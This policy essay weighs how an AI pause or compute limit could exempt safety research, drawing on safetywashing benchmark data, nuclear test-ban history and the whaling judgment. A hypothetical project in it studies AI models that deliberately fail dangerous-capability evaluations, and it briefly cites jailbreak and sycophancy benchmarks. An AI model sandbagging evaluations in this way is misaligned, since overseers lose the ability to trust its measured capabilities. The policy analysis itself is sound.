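A laboratory may say it needs a large training run because some dangers appear only in very capable models. It may well be sincere, but it still ends up with a very capable model. A laboratory also has more to gain from falsely claiming a safety purpose for a large run than for a small experiment, though a large run is harder to hide.

A rule that reserves compute for safety would give companies more reason to label capabilities research as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could require AI companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serving outside users and 25% to safety, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. A company that used that 5% for capabilities research could double its capabilities compute by also using a fifth of its safety compute for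 such research and reporting it as safety work.

Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so that auditors would not have to tell safety research from capabilities research. Competitors could then copy any advance in capabilities, and outsiders could spot flagrant violations.

### How closely safety scores track general ability

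*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. It combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. In the table, 100% would mean that chat models ranked in the same order on capability and safety. A negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

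| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
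| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

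These figures compare finished models rather than tracking research projects. They show that a company could raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model, but they do not show that research on machine ethics makes models more capable. A negative correlation also does not make a benchmark harmless. WMDP has one of the strongest negative correlations, yet OpenAI's researchers used it, among other question sets, to train gpt-oss to be better at biology.

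Newer results are more mixed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other tests of the same kind, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful or harmless requests were an exception. Tests graded by another AI also resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did.

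Wang and colleagues found that a safety test's correlation with general knowledge could depend on how they scored the test. In R-Judge, models must recognize unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge under one scoring method and 0.16 under another. The second method had given 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. A regulator who exempted or banned research based on one such correlation could easily make the wrong decision.

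### Gan's model of dividing compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. The model begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the company devotes 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

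Capabilities research advances with the square root of the compute it gets. If the company halves that share, the pace falls to about 71% and the endpoint comes 4.1 months later. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

danger per month = (danger from current models + danger from advancing further) × e^(−S)

If H is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety compute has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

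Gan assumes that the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator then lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the compute goes to safety research. If the split stays constant, safety's share of compute rises to 14.8% and the probability falls to 58%. If the company instead devotes more than a third of its compute to safety at the start and less later, the probability falls to 51%, with no delay to capabilities. Early safety research helps because the knowledge gained reduces the risk in every later month. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

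Gan also considers a regulator that must choose a fixed split before knowing how well safety research works, and tests 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research does not advance capabilities, the regulator's choice is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best split on the same grid of fixed splits. In the other three, each unit of safety compute also counts as a fifth of a unit of capabilities compute, and the gap reaches 5.9 percentage points at the 11.5% budget.

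Under the same fixed split, spillover itself raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1% to 58.7%. The 5.9-point gap arises because spillover brings the finished AI sooner, which makes up for some of the services customers lost. A regulator who had known this could have put more into safety research.

Spillover matters far more if an agreement bans capabilities research altogether. Let x be the share of compute for capabilities research and s the share for safety. In Gan's spillover formula, the pace of capabilities research relative to full speed is

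√[(x + 0.2s) / 0.51].

With x at 50%, raising s from 5% to 14.8% increases the pace by only 2%. But if x is zero and s is the 25% that Lifland and colleagues suggest, capabilities research continues at 31% of full speed. Gan does not consider this case. The one-fifth is an assumption that nobody has measured, and the square root may make the first few units of compute unrealistically productive. Still, under this formula, a spillover that hardly matters today could undermine a ban.

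An exemption set as a percentage of a company's compute also grows with that compute. If compute doubles every six months, 5% of the total after two years equals 80% of what the company had at the start. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), makes the related point that a laboratory that pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

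Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and that the company obeys. The model therefore covers spillover from honestly labeled work but not deliberate mislabeling.

### Why much safety work is probably harmless

Teaching a model to refuse requests for poison recipes does not make it better at chemistry. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving general capability. If such results are typical, a lot of alignment training would be of little use to a team trying to improve capabilities. But the tests of capability covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so they could have missed a gain or loss in other areas, such as coding.

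Christiano argues more generally that we should expect little spillover because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up. This argument is persuasive while capabilities teams are free to work, but less so under a ban.

Even small experiments can be harmful. Scher cites a study which found that developers worked out around half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A safety team with similar capacity could make the same kind of discovery.

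But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Anthropic's agents found when their method did not help Claude Sonnet 4. A laboratory would often need a much larger run to learn whether a small discovery was useful, and inspectors are more likely to notice a run of that size. An agreement could therefore leave most small projects alone and concentrate on large runs, research agents and methods that improve general performance.

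### Whether any developer has used safety research as cover

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer using safety research as cover for prohibited development. One reason is that no international agreement yet prohibits such development, so companies have had little need for cover.

Spillover and misleading marketing are better documented than deliberate concealment. OpenAI developed RLHF openly, and its commercial value was known. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting a test called BBQ Disambiguated as a safety measure, although its creators had presented it as ordinary question-answering. They also say that researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to attract grants. Such labels may mislead the public or funders, but they do not hide prohibited work.

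Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects that regulation based on safety cases, which are companies' arguments that their models are safe, would provide something like cover. Because nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, Westover thinks companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. This forecast concerns weak regulation more than secret projects.

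The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely see how a company uses its chips. Even the companies may not keep records that would show this. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but Gan reports that the figure is based on best-effort labels from a single week.

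## What nuclear test bans permit in the name of safety

The label given to an activity matters less when an agreement limits something that instruments can measure. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, whatever the reason for it, but leaves weapons laboratories free to do research that stops short of one. The nuclear powers had wanted the treaty to allow some small explosions, partly to check that their warheads were safe, and it took more than two years of talks before all of them gave up the idea.

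### Chain reactions and yield

When a neutron hits a plutonium atom, the atom can split, releasing energy and a few more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 350 after ten generations, and the reaction dies out. If k is 2, they multiply to about a million. Material with k below 1 is subcritical, and material with k above 1 is supercritical.

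A warhead's designers raise k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, by squeezing the plutonium or uranium with high explosive. In a subcritical experiment, they use so little nuclear material, or squeeze it so gently, that k never reaches 1. In a hydronuclear experiment, k may rise slightly above 1, and a small chain reaction starts before the material flies apart. The yield is the energy released, stated as the weight of high explosive that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons, whereas a hydronuclear experiment can yield less than a gram.

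### The Los Alamos safety experiments

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 under a voluntary moratorium. In June 1959, two designers at Los Alamos warned that several American warheads might not be "one-point safe". A warhead is one-point safe if setting off its high explosive at a single point, as a plane crash might, causes no significant nuclear yield. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that the warning cast doubt on four weapon systems already in service.

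Before the moratorium, engineers would have settled the safety question with a nuclear test. Such tests could go badly wrong. Rodgers and Bermudez write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that one in December 1957 unexpectedly yielded 500 tons.

Los Alamos proposed a more cautious method. Its scientists would start with too little nuclear material to react and add slightly more each time until they detected the beginnings of a reaction. President Eisenhower approved the plan after hearing that no experiment would yield more than one pound. On December 31, 1959, the laboratory learned that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. Two days earlier, Eisenhower had said publicly that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but the government did not announce these experiments.

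Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in 1960 and 1961, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos yield was 0.4 pounds, and all the others were less than a tenth of that. Only a few of the experiments reached criticality, so most would be legal under today's treaty.

The safety problem was real, and engineers modified one of the suspect weapons because of the results. When an American bomber later crashed near Palomares, Spain, the high explosive in one such bomb detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the modification.

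But the experiments also helped the weapons program. Many of the laboratory's testing experts had moved to other work, so it assembled a new team to address the safety problem. This restored some of the skills the United States needed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Thorn and Westervelt count this as a benefit. A Soviet official who knew about it could reasonably have called it preparation for the end of the moratorium.

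The permitted yield also tended to grow. During test-ban talks in the late 1970s, American officials decided that a treaty should allow such experiments with yields up to 100 pounds, 250 times the largest yield in the Los Alamos experiments.

### How the negotiators arrived at zero

When talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in January 1994, the five recognized nuclear powers met privately to discuss what they called "activities not prohibited". *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that their preferred limits were very far apart.

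| State | Largest yield it wanted to permit |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100–300 tons |
| China | officially none, but perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit |

The American figure came from warhead safety. The United States called a warhead one-point safe if the chance of an accident yielding more than 1.8 kilograms was below one in a million, and it treated anything up to that yield as "zero". The other powers were suspicious, and the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that many believed American scientists could learn a good deal about weapon design even at that level.

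Britain and France also wanted a clause allowing safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one every five or ten years. The non-nuclear states all opposed this. So did China, Russia and the United States, since nobody could verify that a government was not using its safety tests to improve its weapons. India and Pakistan argued in effect that a government with doubts about a weapon's safety should get rid of the weapon. Britain and France dropped the clause in April 1995.

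In June 1995 the American defense secretary acknowledged that the government was still considering limits on test yields as high as several hundred tons, and the Pentagon wanted 500. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, two physicists at an environmental group, had shown that tests of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check new designs, so such a limit would have allowed much more than safety work.

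Around the same time, France announced that it would resume full-scale testing in the Pacific. Protesters in many countries boycotted French wine, and test-ban supporters sent the White House large numbers of letters. JASON (1995), a group of scientists who advise the American government, examined whether tests at various yields would increase confidence in the country's warheads and concluded that tests below a thousand tons of TNT would do little for safety. On August 10 France endorsed a "truly comprehensive" ban, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September, China by March 1996 and Russia formally that May.

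A zero-yield limit had a practical advantage, because any higher limit would have suited some laboratories better than others. China also refused to treat a yield equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT as zero. According to the Acronym Institute, the real choice was between true zero and a limit far higher than the Americans wanted.

Some states wanted to ban more than explosions. Germany and Sweden proposed outlawing preparations for a test, and Indonesia proposed banning computer simulations. Iran wanted to close the test sites, but the United States refused, saying they were also research laboratories. All these proposals failed. As a result, the CTBT has no research exemption based on purpose. A government may conduct subcritical experiments to check an old warhead or to design a new one, but it may not conduct even a one-pound hydronuclear test to prevent an accident.

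### Stockpile stewardship

Clinton attached six conditions to the zero-yield ban. The U.S. government would fund a long-term "stockpile stewardship" program, maintain modern weapons laboratories and keep a basic ability to resume testing. It would also improve its monitoring and intelligence. If officials could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead, Clinton was prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. Russia later announced a very similar list.

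Stewardship means maintaining warheads and checking that they would work, without exploding them. Scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with data from past tests. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which cost about $3.5 billion, 192 laser beams compress tiny capsules of hydrogen to study fusion. Since 1997 the laboratories have also conducted subcritical experiments underground in Nevada. *Subcritical Experiments* (Drell, Dyson and colleagues, 1997) reviewed the first two in advance, including the arrangements for peer review of criticality.

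Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the military commander responsible for nuclear forces assess the warheads and report whether any problem requires a nuclear test. For fiscal year 2024, Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, about $19 billion for weapons activities. Much of that money goes to refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories rather than to research.

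Critics think this bargain gave the laboratories too much. The Western States Legal Foundation argued that experiments meant to replace the design information from underground tests went against the spirit of a test ban, "if not the letter". The Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* complains that the Department of Energy asked JASON to review the program using questions that invited approval. One question was whether the program maintained and renewed the laboratories' technical skills.

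The main defense of Clinton's compromise is political. According to UNIDIR's history, he had to make it to save the negotiations. The stockpile stewardship program also split the laboratories' opposition to a test ban, because some scientists wanted to continue testing while others had an interest in the well-funded new projects.

The program preserves design skill, as its supporters openly say, but whether it can produce radically new weapons is much less clear. In 1996 John Holum, the head of the American arms control agency, said that without tests the nuclear powers could not "pursue confidently" ideas such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Designers could still work on such ideas, but a military would probably hesitate to rely on an untested weapon.

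The exemption also favors the most advanced countries. Any state may run simulations, but the United States can check its simulations against 1,054 past tests and China against only 45. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who chaired the talks in 1994, complained that advanced countries tend to ban an activity for everyone once they no longer need it.

### Measuring close to the line

Even a subcritical experiment releases a trace of nuclear energy, because plutonium atoms occasionally split by themselves, but the reaction does not sustain itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers all understand the treaty's zero-yield standard to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The negotiators did not write this definition into the text, though, and Rodgers and Bermudez think its absence makes accusations of cheating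 harder to settle.

Detection is a bigger problem. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. At known test sites, where scientists have records of earlier explosions for comparison, it may detect explosions of a few tons or less. But a government can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In hard rock, this may make the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. In salt, the largest recorded reduction is a factor of 70.

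A hydronuclear test with a yield of a few pounds of TNT is far smaller still. From a distance it could look just like a legal subcritical experiment, which uses the same tunnels, explosives and nuclear material. To tell them apart, an inspector would probably need radiation detectors close to the experiment. The treaty allows on-site inspections at short notice, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

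### Accusations against Russia and China

In 2019 the head of American military intelligence said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests. On February 6, 2026, the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on June 22, 2020, and said it was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

The public evidence is a very small tremor. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes American officials who say a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site. One of them, Christopher Yeaw, called it a "probable explosion", the Star Tribune reported. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's monitoring organization, said its network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, but that these data alone could not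 show their cause.

Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The signal had a pattern that can indicate an explosion, but earthquakes can produce a similar one, particularly when only one good station records them. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one part of Lop Nur from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, and that American intelligence agencies have evidence the public cannot see.

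China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. Russia says it is observing its moratorium, although Yeaw said Russia too had tested covertly, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody can settle the matter from the public evidence.

Even proof of a tiny test would not reveal its purpose. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have wanted to make its warheads safer, improve their design, or learn what another country's hidden test would look like. They also think a safety experiment could have accidentally produced a nuclear yield. The detection motive is plausible because the United States also studies how to detect hidden tests, though without nuclear material. On September 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear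 explosion, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

The accusations have put the American moratorium in doubt. On October 30, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explained that it was unclear whether this meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Trump then told a television interviewer that Russia and China were testing and "we're gonna test also". In February 2026, Yeaw said the United States would no longer "play on a nonlevel playing field".

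By October the United States had not resumed nuclear explosions. RT's *Ульянов* (2026) reported in November that Russia would respond if the United States or others resumed them. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the opportunity to catch up.

### Proposals for visits

Arms control groups suggested in 2005 that the nuclear powers show one another what happens at their test sites, but some governments called the idea premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, said the United States was open to a reciprocal arrangement in which foreign observers would bring radiation detectors to subcritical experiments. Unlike distant seismic stations, such detectors could help show whether an experiment had stayed subcritical.

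China raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories during meetings in 2026, according to a CNN source quoted in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) reported that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. But Feshchuk's *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (2026) noted that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman denied that the two countries were discussing such exchanges. Yeaw has also complained that China will not allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its own test site.

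Rodgers and Bermudez want the five powers to agree on a definition of a nuclear test and to visit one another's sites. If the United States insists on testing, they think unrestricted secret testing would be worse than an agreement that permits monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons, or an exception for safety tests. Either would revive an idea that the negotiators rejected in 1995. A 500-ton limit would allow more than safety checks. According to Liang, American scientists concluded in 2012 that tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country develop better implosion designs.

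### Why AI has no equivalent of zero yield

Negotiators of an AI agreement could count the FLOP in a training run, but no known number of FLOP marks a physical change like the start of a chain reaction. Better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and elicitation can make an existing model more capable. The nuclear negotiators could also settle on a limit of zero because their scientists had other ways to maintain warheads. AI safety researchers cannot do most of their work without training or running models. An AI agreement would therefore need a limit above zero, and each government would have reason to seek one that suited its own laboratories. France, for example, held out for one of the highest nuclear limits when its simulations were not yet good enough to replace tests.

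## Tests for deciding which research is exempt

No physical threshold separates safe AI research from dangerous research, so negotiators would have to write a test to tell them apart. The test could depend on the researchers' goal (purpose), whether the project is a sensible way to reach that goal (design), or whether the work would advance the forbidden capability (effect). Negotiators could instead exempt only the people or activities on an official list.

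A hypothetical company wants to know whether advanced models deliberately fail dangerous capability evaluations. It asks permission to train six models at 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, five times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The question is worth studying because evaluations are of little use if models can cheat on them. But if the request is approved, the company will have six models that nobody else may build.

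### Stated purpose

Under a purpose test, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, a reviewer must know what the staff and their managers intend and whether they are likely to change their minds. A company's emails might show that its scientists care about evaluations, but they would show much less about what its chief executive will do with the models in two years.

In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding consider hostile intent practically impossible to prove. They would instead grade each biological facility from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on four things an auditor can observe: technical risk (such as holding dangerous germs without a good reason), executive oversight (safety committees and training), negligence (missing safety plans or staff checks), and transparency (accepting audits and peer review). A facility in the worst tier could face an international investigation.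 Bijl and colleagues hope governments would find a bad grade easier to accept than an accusation of making weapons.

The scheme would probably be better at finding carelessness than a weapons program. Bijl and colleagues suggest averaging the four grades, so a facility with the worst grade (4) for technical risk and the best grade (1) for the other three would average 1.75. That is better than the tier for work that is probably peaceful but somewhat sloppy. A well-funded secret program could easily afford good safety committees, so an AI version should let a very bad grade for technical risk trigger an inquiry by itself.

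A stated purpose is still worth having in writing, because reviewers can later compare it with what the laboratory did.

### The whaling judgment

International judges made that comparison in a case about Japanese whaling. The 1946 whaling convention allows member governments to permit their nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Article VIII exempts such whaling from the convention's other rules, lets the government set the number of whales killed, and allows the sale of the meat.

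In 1982 the convention's governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986. The next season it began a research program in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

A larger program, JARPA II, followed in November 2005. It aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track changes in whale populations and improve the management of minke whales. Australia sued Japan in 2010. The table compares Japan's plan with its catch and is based on the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

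| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850 | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50 | None |

The Court declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review, but the judges thought these described good research rather than research in general. They accepted that JARPA II broadly counted as scientific research, then asked whether Japan was killing whales "for purposes of" that research. To decide this, they checked whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Japan's own opinion could not settle the question, and the private motives of individual officials did not matter. The judges also did not ask whether the aims were important or whether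 Japan had chosen the best possible methods.

JARPA II did badly even by this fairly generous standard. Japan had roughly doubled its minke target without explaining why aims so similar to the old ones required so many more whales. By its own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to answer its research questions. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using nonlethal methods more, such as biopsies and satellite tags.

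When catches fell far short of the targets, Japan said it could still get meaningful results, which suggested that the targets had been too high. By then its ships had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither dealt with the program's aims.

On March 31, 2014, the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the exemption. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more for JARPA II. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that it made no sense to call the program scientific research and then deny that its permits were for purposes of scientific research. The majority's distinction is still useful, because an organization can run a real experiment and use it as an excuse to do far more than the experiment needs.

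After the judgment, Japan had to justify a smaller catch target, but it still decided for itself whether to go on whaling. It killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then began a new research program there with a target of 333 minke whales a year. This was about a third of JARPA II's combined target of 950, but more than three times the minke catch of 2012–13. In October 2015 Japan stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. It left the IWC in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

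### The design test applied to an AI project

A reviewer could examine the company's six large models in much the same way, starting with their size and number. The company should have to explain what it expects to learn at 5 × 10^24 FLOP that it could not learn at 10^23, and why it needs six models. If the same explanation would support training only two, the company has not justified the other four.

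Studying smaller or existing models is the equivalent of studying whales with biopsies and satellite tags instead of killing them. If the company has never looked for deliberate failure in its existing models, it should do that first. If it has found deliberate failure in a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, it can probably do much of the research on models of that size.

Once the work begins, reviewers can compare the plan with what the company does. They should be suspicious if it trains all six models but runs the promised experiments on only one, or if after two years it has nothing to report but a pilot study. Some results may be too dangerous to publish, so reviewers should accept confidential reports as well as published papers.

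The use of a research project's products matters more for AI than it did for whaling. The International Court of Justice had no objection to Japan selling whale meat to fund research, provided it killed no more whales than the research justified. Unlike whale meat, a trained model can bring in revenue for years or help a company build a better model. A research permit should therefore specify who may keep the models, what they may use them for, and when they must delete them.

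The main weakness of the design test is that it does not assess the stated aim. Suppose a company wants to study how deception changes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The study requires a model of 10^26 FLOP, so even a flawless experiment would produce a forbidden system. An agreement would need another rule to stop this project, such as an absolute limit on size.

The test is also demanding for reviewers, who need to know what a sensible experiment looks like and have access to plans, code and results. The whaling judges had help from scientific experts on both sides, who agreed that Japan's method for setting its minke target lacked transparency. Japan's failure to explain itself also helped the judges, but a company that had read the judgment would prepare much better paperwork.

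### Effect on capabilities

Under an effect test, reviewers decide whether research is exempt based on whether it makes AI more capable, regardless of the researchers' motives. They have to predict what a project will lead to, which the researchers themselves often don't know, as in the mousepox study.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to avoid this problem by sorting work into categories instead of measuring each project's effect. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on "capabilities activities". The limit would not cover "narrow safety activities", "narrow product development" or giving outsiders access to models.

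Westover and Sheffield want a definition of restricted research that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it. Reasonable experts should also be able to agree how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. The simplest definition that meets these conditions would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to allow some exceptions, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety.

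They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy to define perfectly, and they would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than overlook work that speeds up AI. If the exceptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest dropping the one for narrow safety activities, the one for narrow product development, or both.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Each company would log its computing jobs, including the code and data behind its research. People and AI systems would classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the classifications.

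Suppose the company in the invented project finds a training method that stops models from failing tests on purpose. The method makes evaluations more trustworthy, but it may also make the models more useful, since models could also be holding back on ordinary work. If so, Dean and Larsen's rule would count the research as capabilities work.

Read literally, "any positive effect" would cover a great deal of alignment research. Dean and Larsen are less strict elsewhere, allowing non-capabilities research to have "minimal" side effects on capabilities. They think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt compute for large gains. That may be enough for a first proposal, but a regulator would have to choose between "any" and "minimal", because companies would argue about the projects that fall between the two.

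When a rule only limits capabilities research, it is reasonable to prefer false positives. If a reviewer wrongly counts a safety project as capabilities work, the project uses up part of the company's allowance but can still go ahead. Under a ban, the same mistake would stop the project.

Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how their definition treats work that needs hardly any compute. That view is sensible for a rule that limits compute, but it would be riskier under a ban, since small experiments have produced important training methods.

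A narrower effect test would check for particular dangers instead of any progress. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources to other work. Most alignment research would probably be unaffected, but someone would have to identify the dangerous activities in advance.

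### A list of authorized testers

With a list of license holders, the regulator needs to know who the applicants are, whether they can keep dangerous material secure, and whether they obey the conditions of their license. It does not have to judge every experiment. A list can also name topics instead of people, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for controlled and prohibited research.

Britain has chosen to use a list of approved testers for one kind of AI test. Creating sexual images of children is a crime there, even to test whether an AI model can produce them. The government's November 2025 announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, set out a plan to protect such testers. The technology secretary and the home secretary would be able to authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove such images from the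 internet. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that authorized testers could check models before release. The government also promised to consult experts on safeguards for the testing, including ways to prevent leaks.

The plan was an amendment to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act also creates a separate offense of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. That offense had not come into force by August 2026. The testing plan, too, depends on further decisions by ministers, who must choose the testers.

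The new offense also shows how a researcher without a license could be at risk. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This is a purpose test with the burden of proof on the defendant. The intelligence agencies have their own defense, as do Ofcom (the online safety regulator) and people who assist it. A university researcher who built such a model to test a detector could try the crime-prevention defense, but might not learn whether it worked until the trial, whereas a researcher with a license would know before starting that the work was allowed.

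A list fails if the regulator trusts the wrong people. A licensed laboratory can use its official status to deflect questions, as Biopreparat did with its status as a civilian drug organization. A developer on the British list might also be checking its own product, which would give it an interest in finding nothing wrong. The British plan limits the possible damage by giving testers a narrow task, whereas a license for "alignment research" would be far harder to supervise.

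Regulators can combine a list with other tests. For example, the company in the hypothetical project might be licensed to test existing models for deliberate failure without a review of each experiment, but it would still have to pass a design review before training anything above the agreement's limit.

### Who decides, and how to appeal

Article VIII of the whaling convention let the Japanese government issue permits to a Japanese research foundation, so Japan was judging its own program until Australia sued. A national AI regulator would have a similar conflict of interest if it could exempt its country's leading company from an international ban.

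The IWC's Scientific Committee reviewed research permits but could only comment on them. Japan launched JARPA II before the committee had finished its final review of the previous program. Even so, the Court found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans. Japan had followed the review procedure and still broken the treaty's main rules. Yusuf argued that the committee, not the Court, should judge research plans. Scientists are better qualified to do so, but the committee's judgment would have had little effect because it had no power to stop a hunt.

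Experts with that power can cause other problems if they have no clear standard to apply. Westover criticizes a safety-case system in which a company would have to halt development if auditors found its safety argument unconvincing. Westover expects the arguments to be complicated and the auditors' decisions unprincipled. Lifland and colleagues warn that subjective risk assessment is also more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. An official could approve an ally's project, refuse a rival's, and give a plausible scientific reason for each decision. Written questions about size, alternatives and results would at least make such favoritism easier to spot.

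The whaling judgment could not be appealed, which is normal for a dispute between governments before that court. But a scientist whose application has been misunderstood needs a way to appeal, preferably to people who did not make the first decision and can see the confidential parts of the file. Other parties to the agreement should also be able to challenge an approval, as Australia did in the whaling case.

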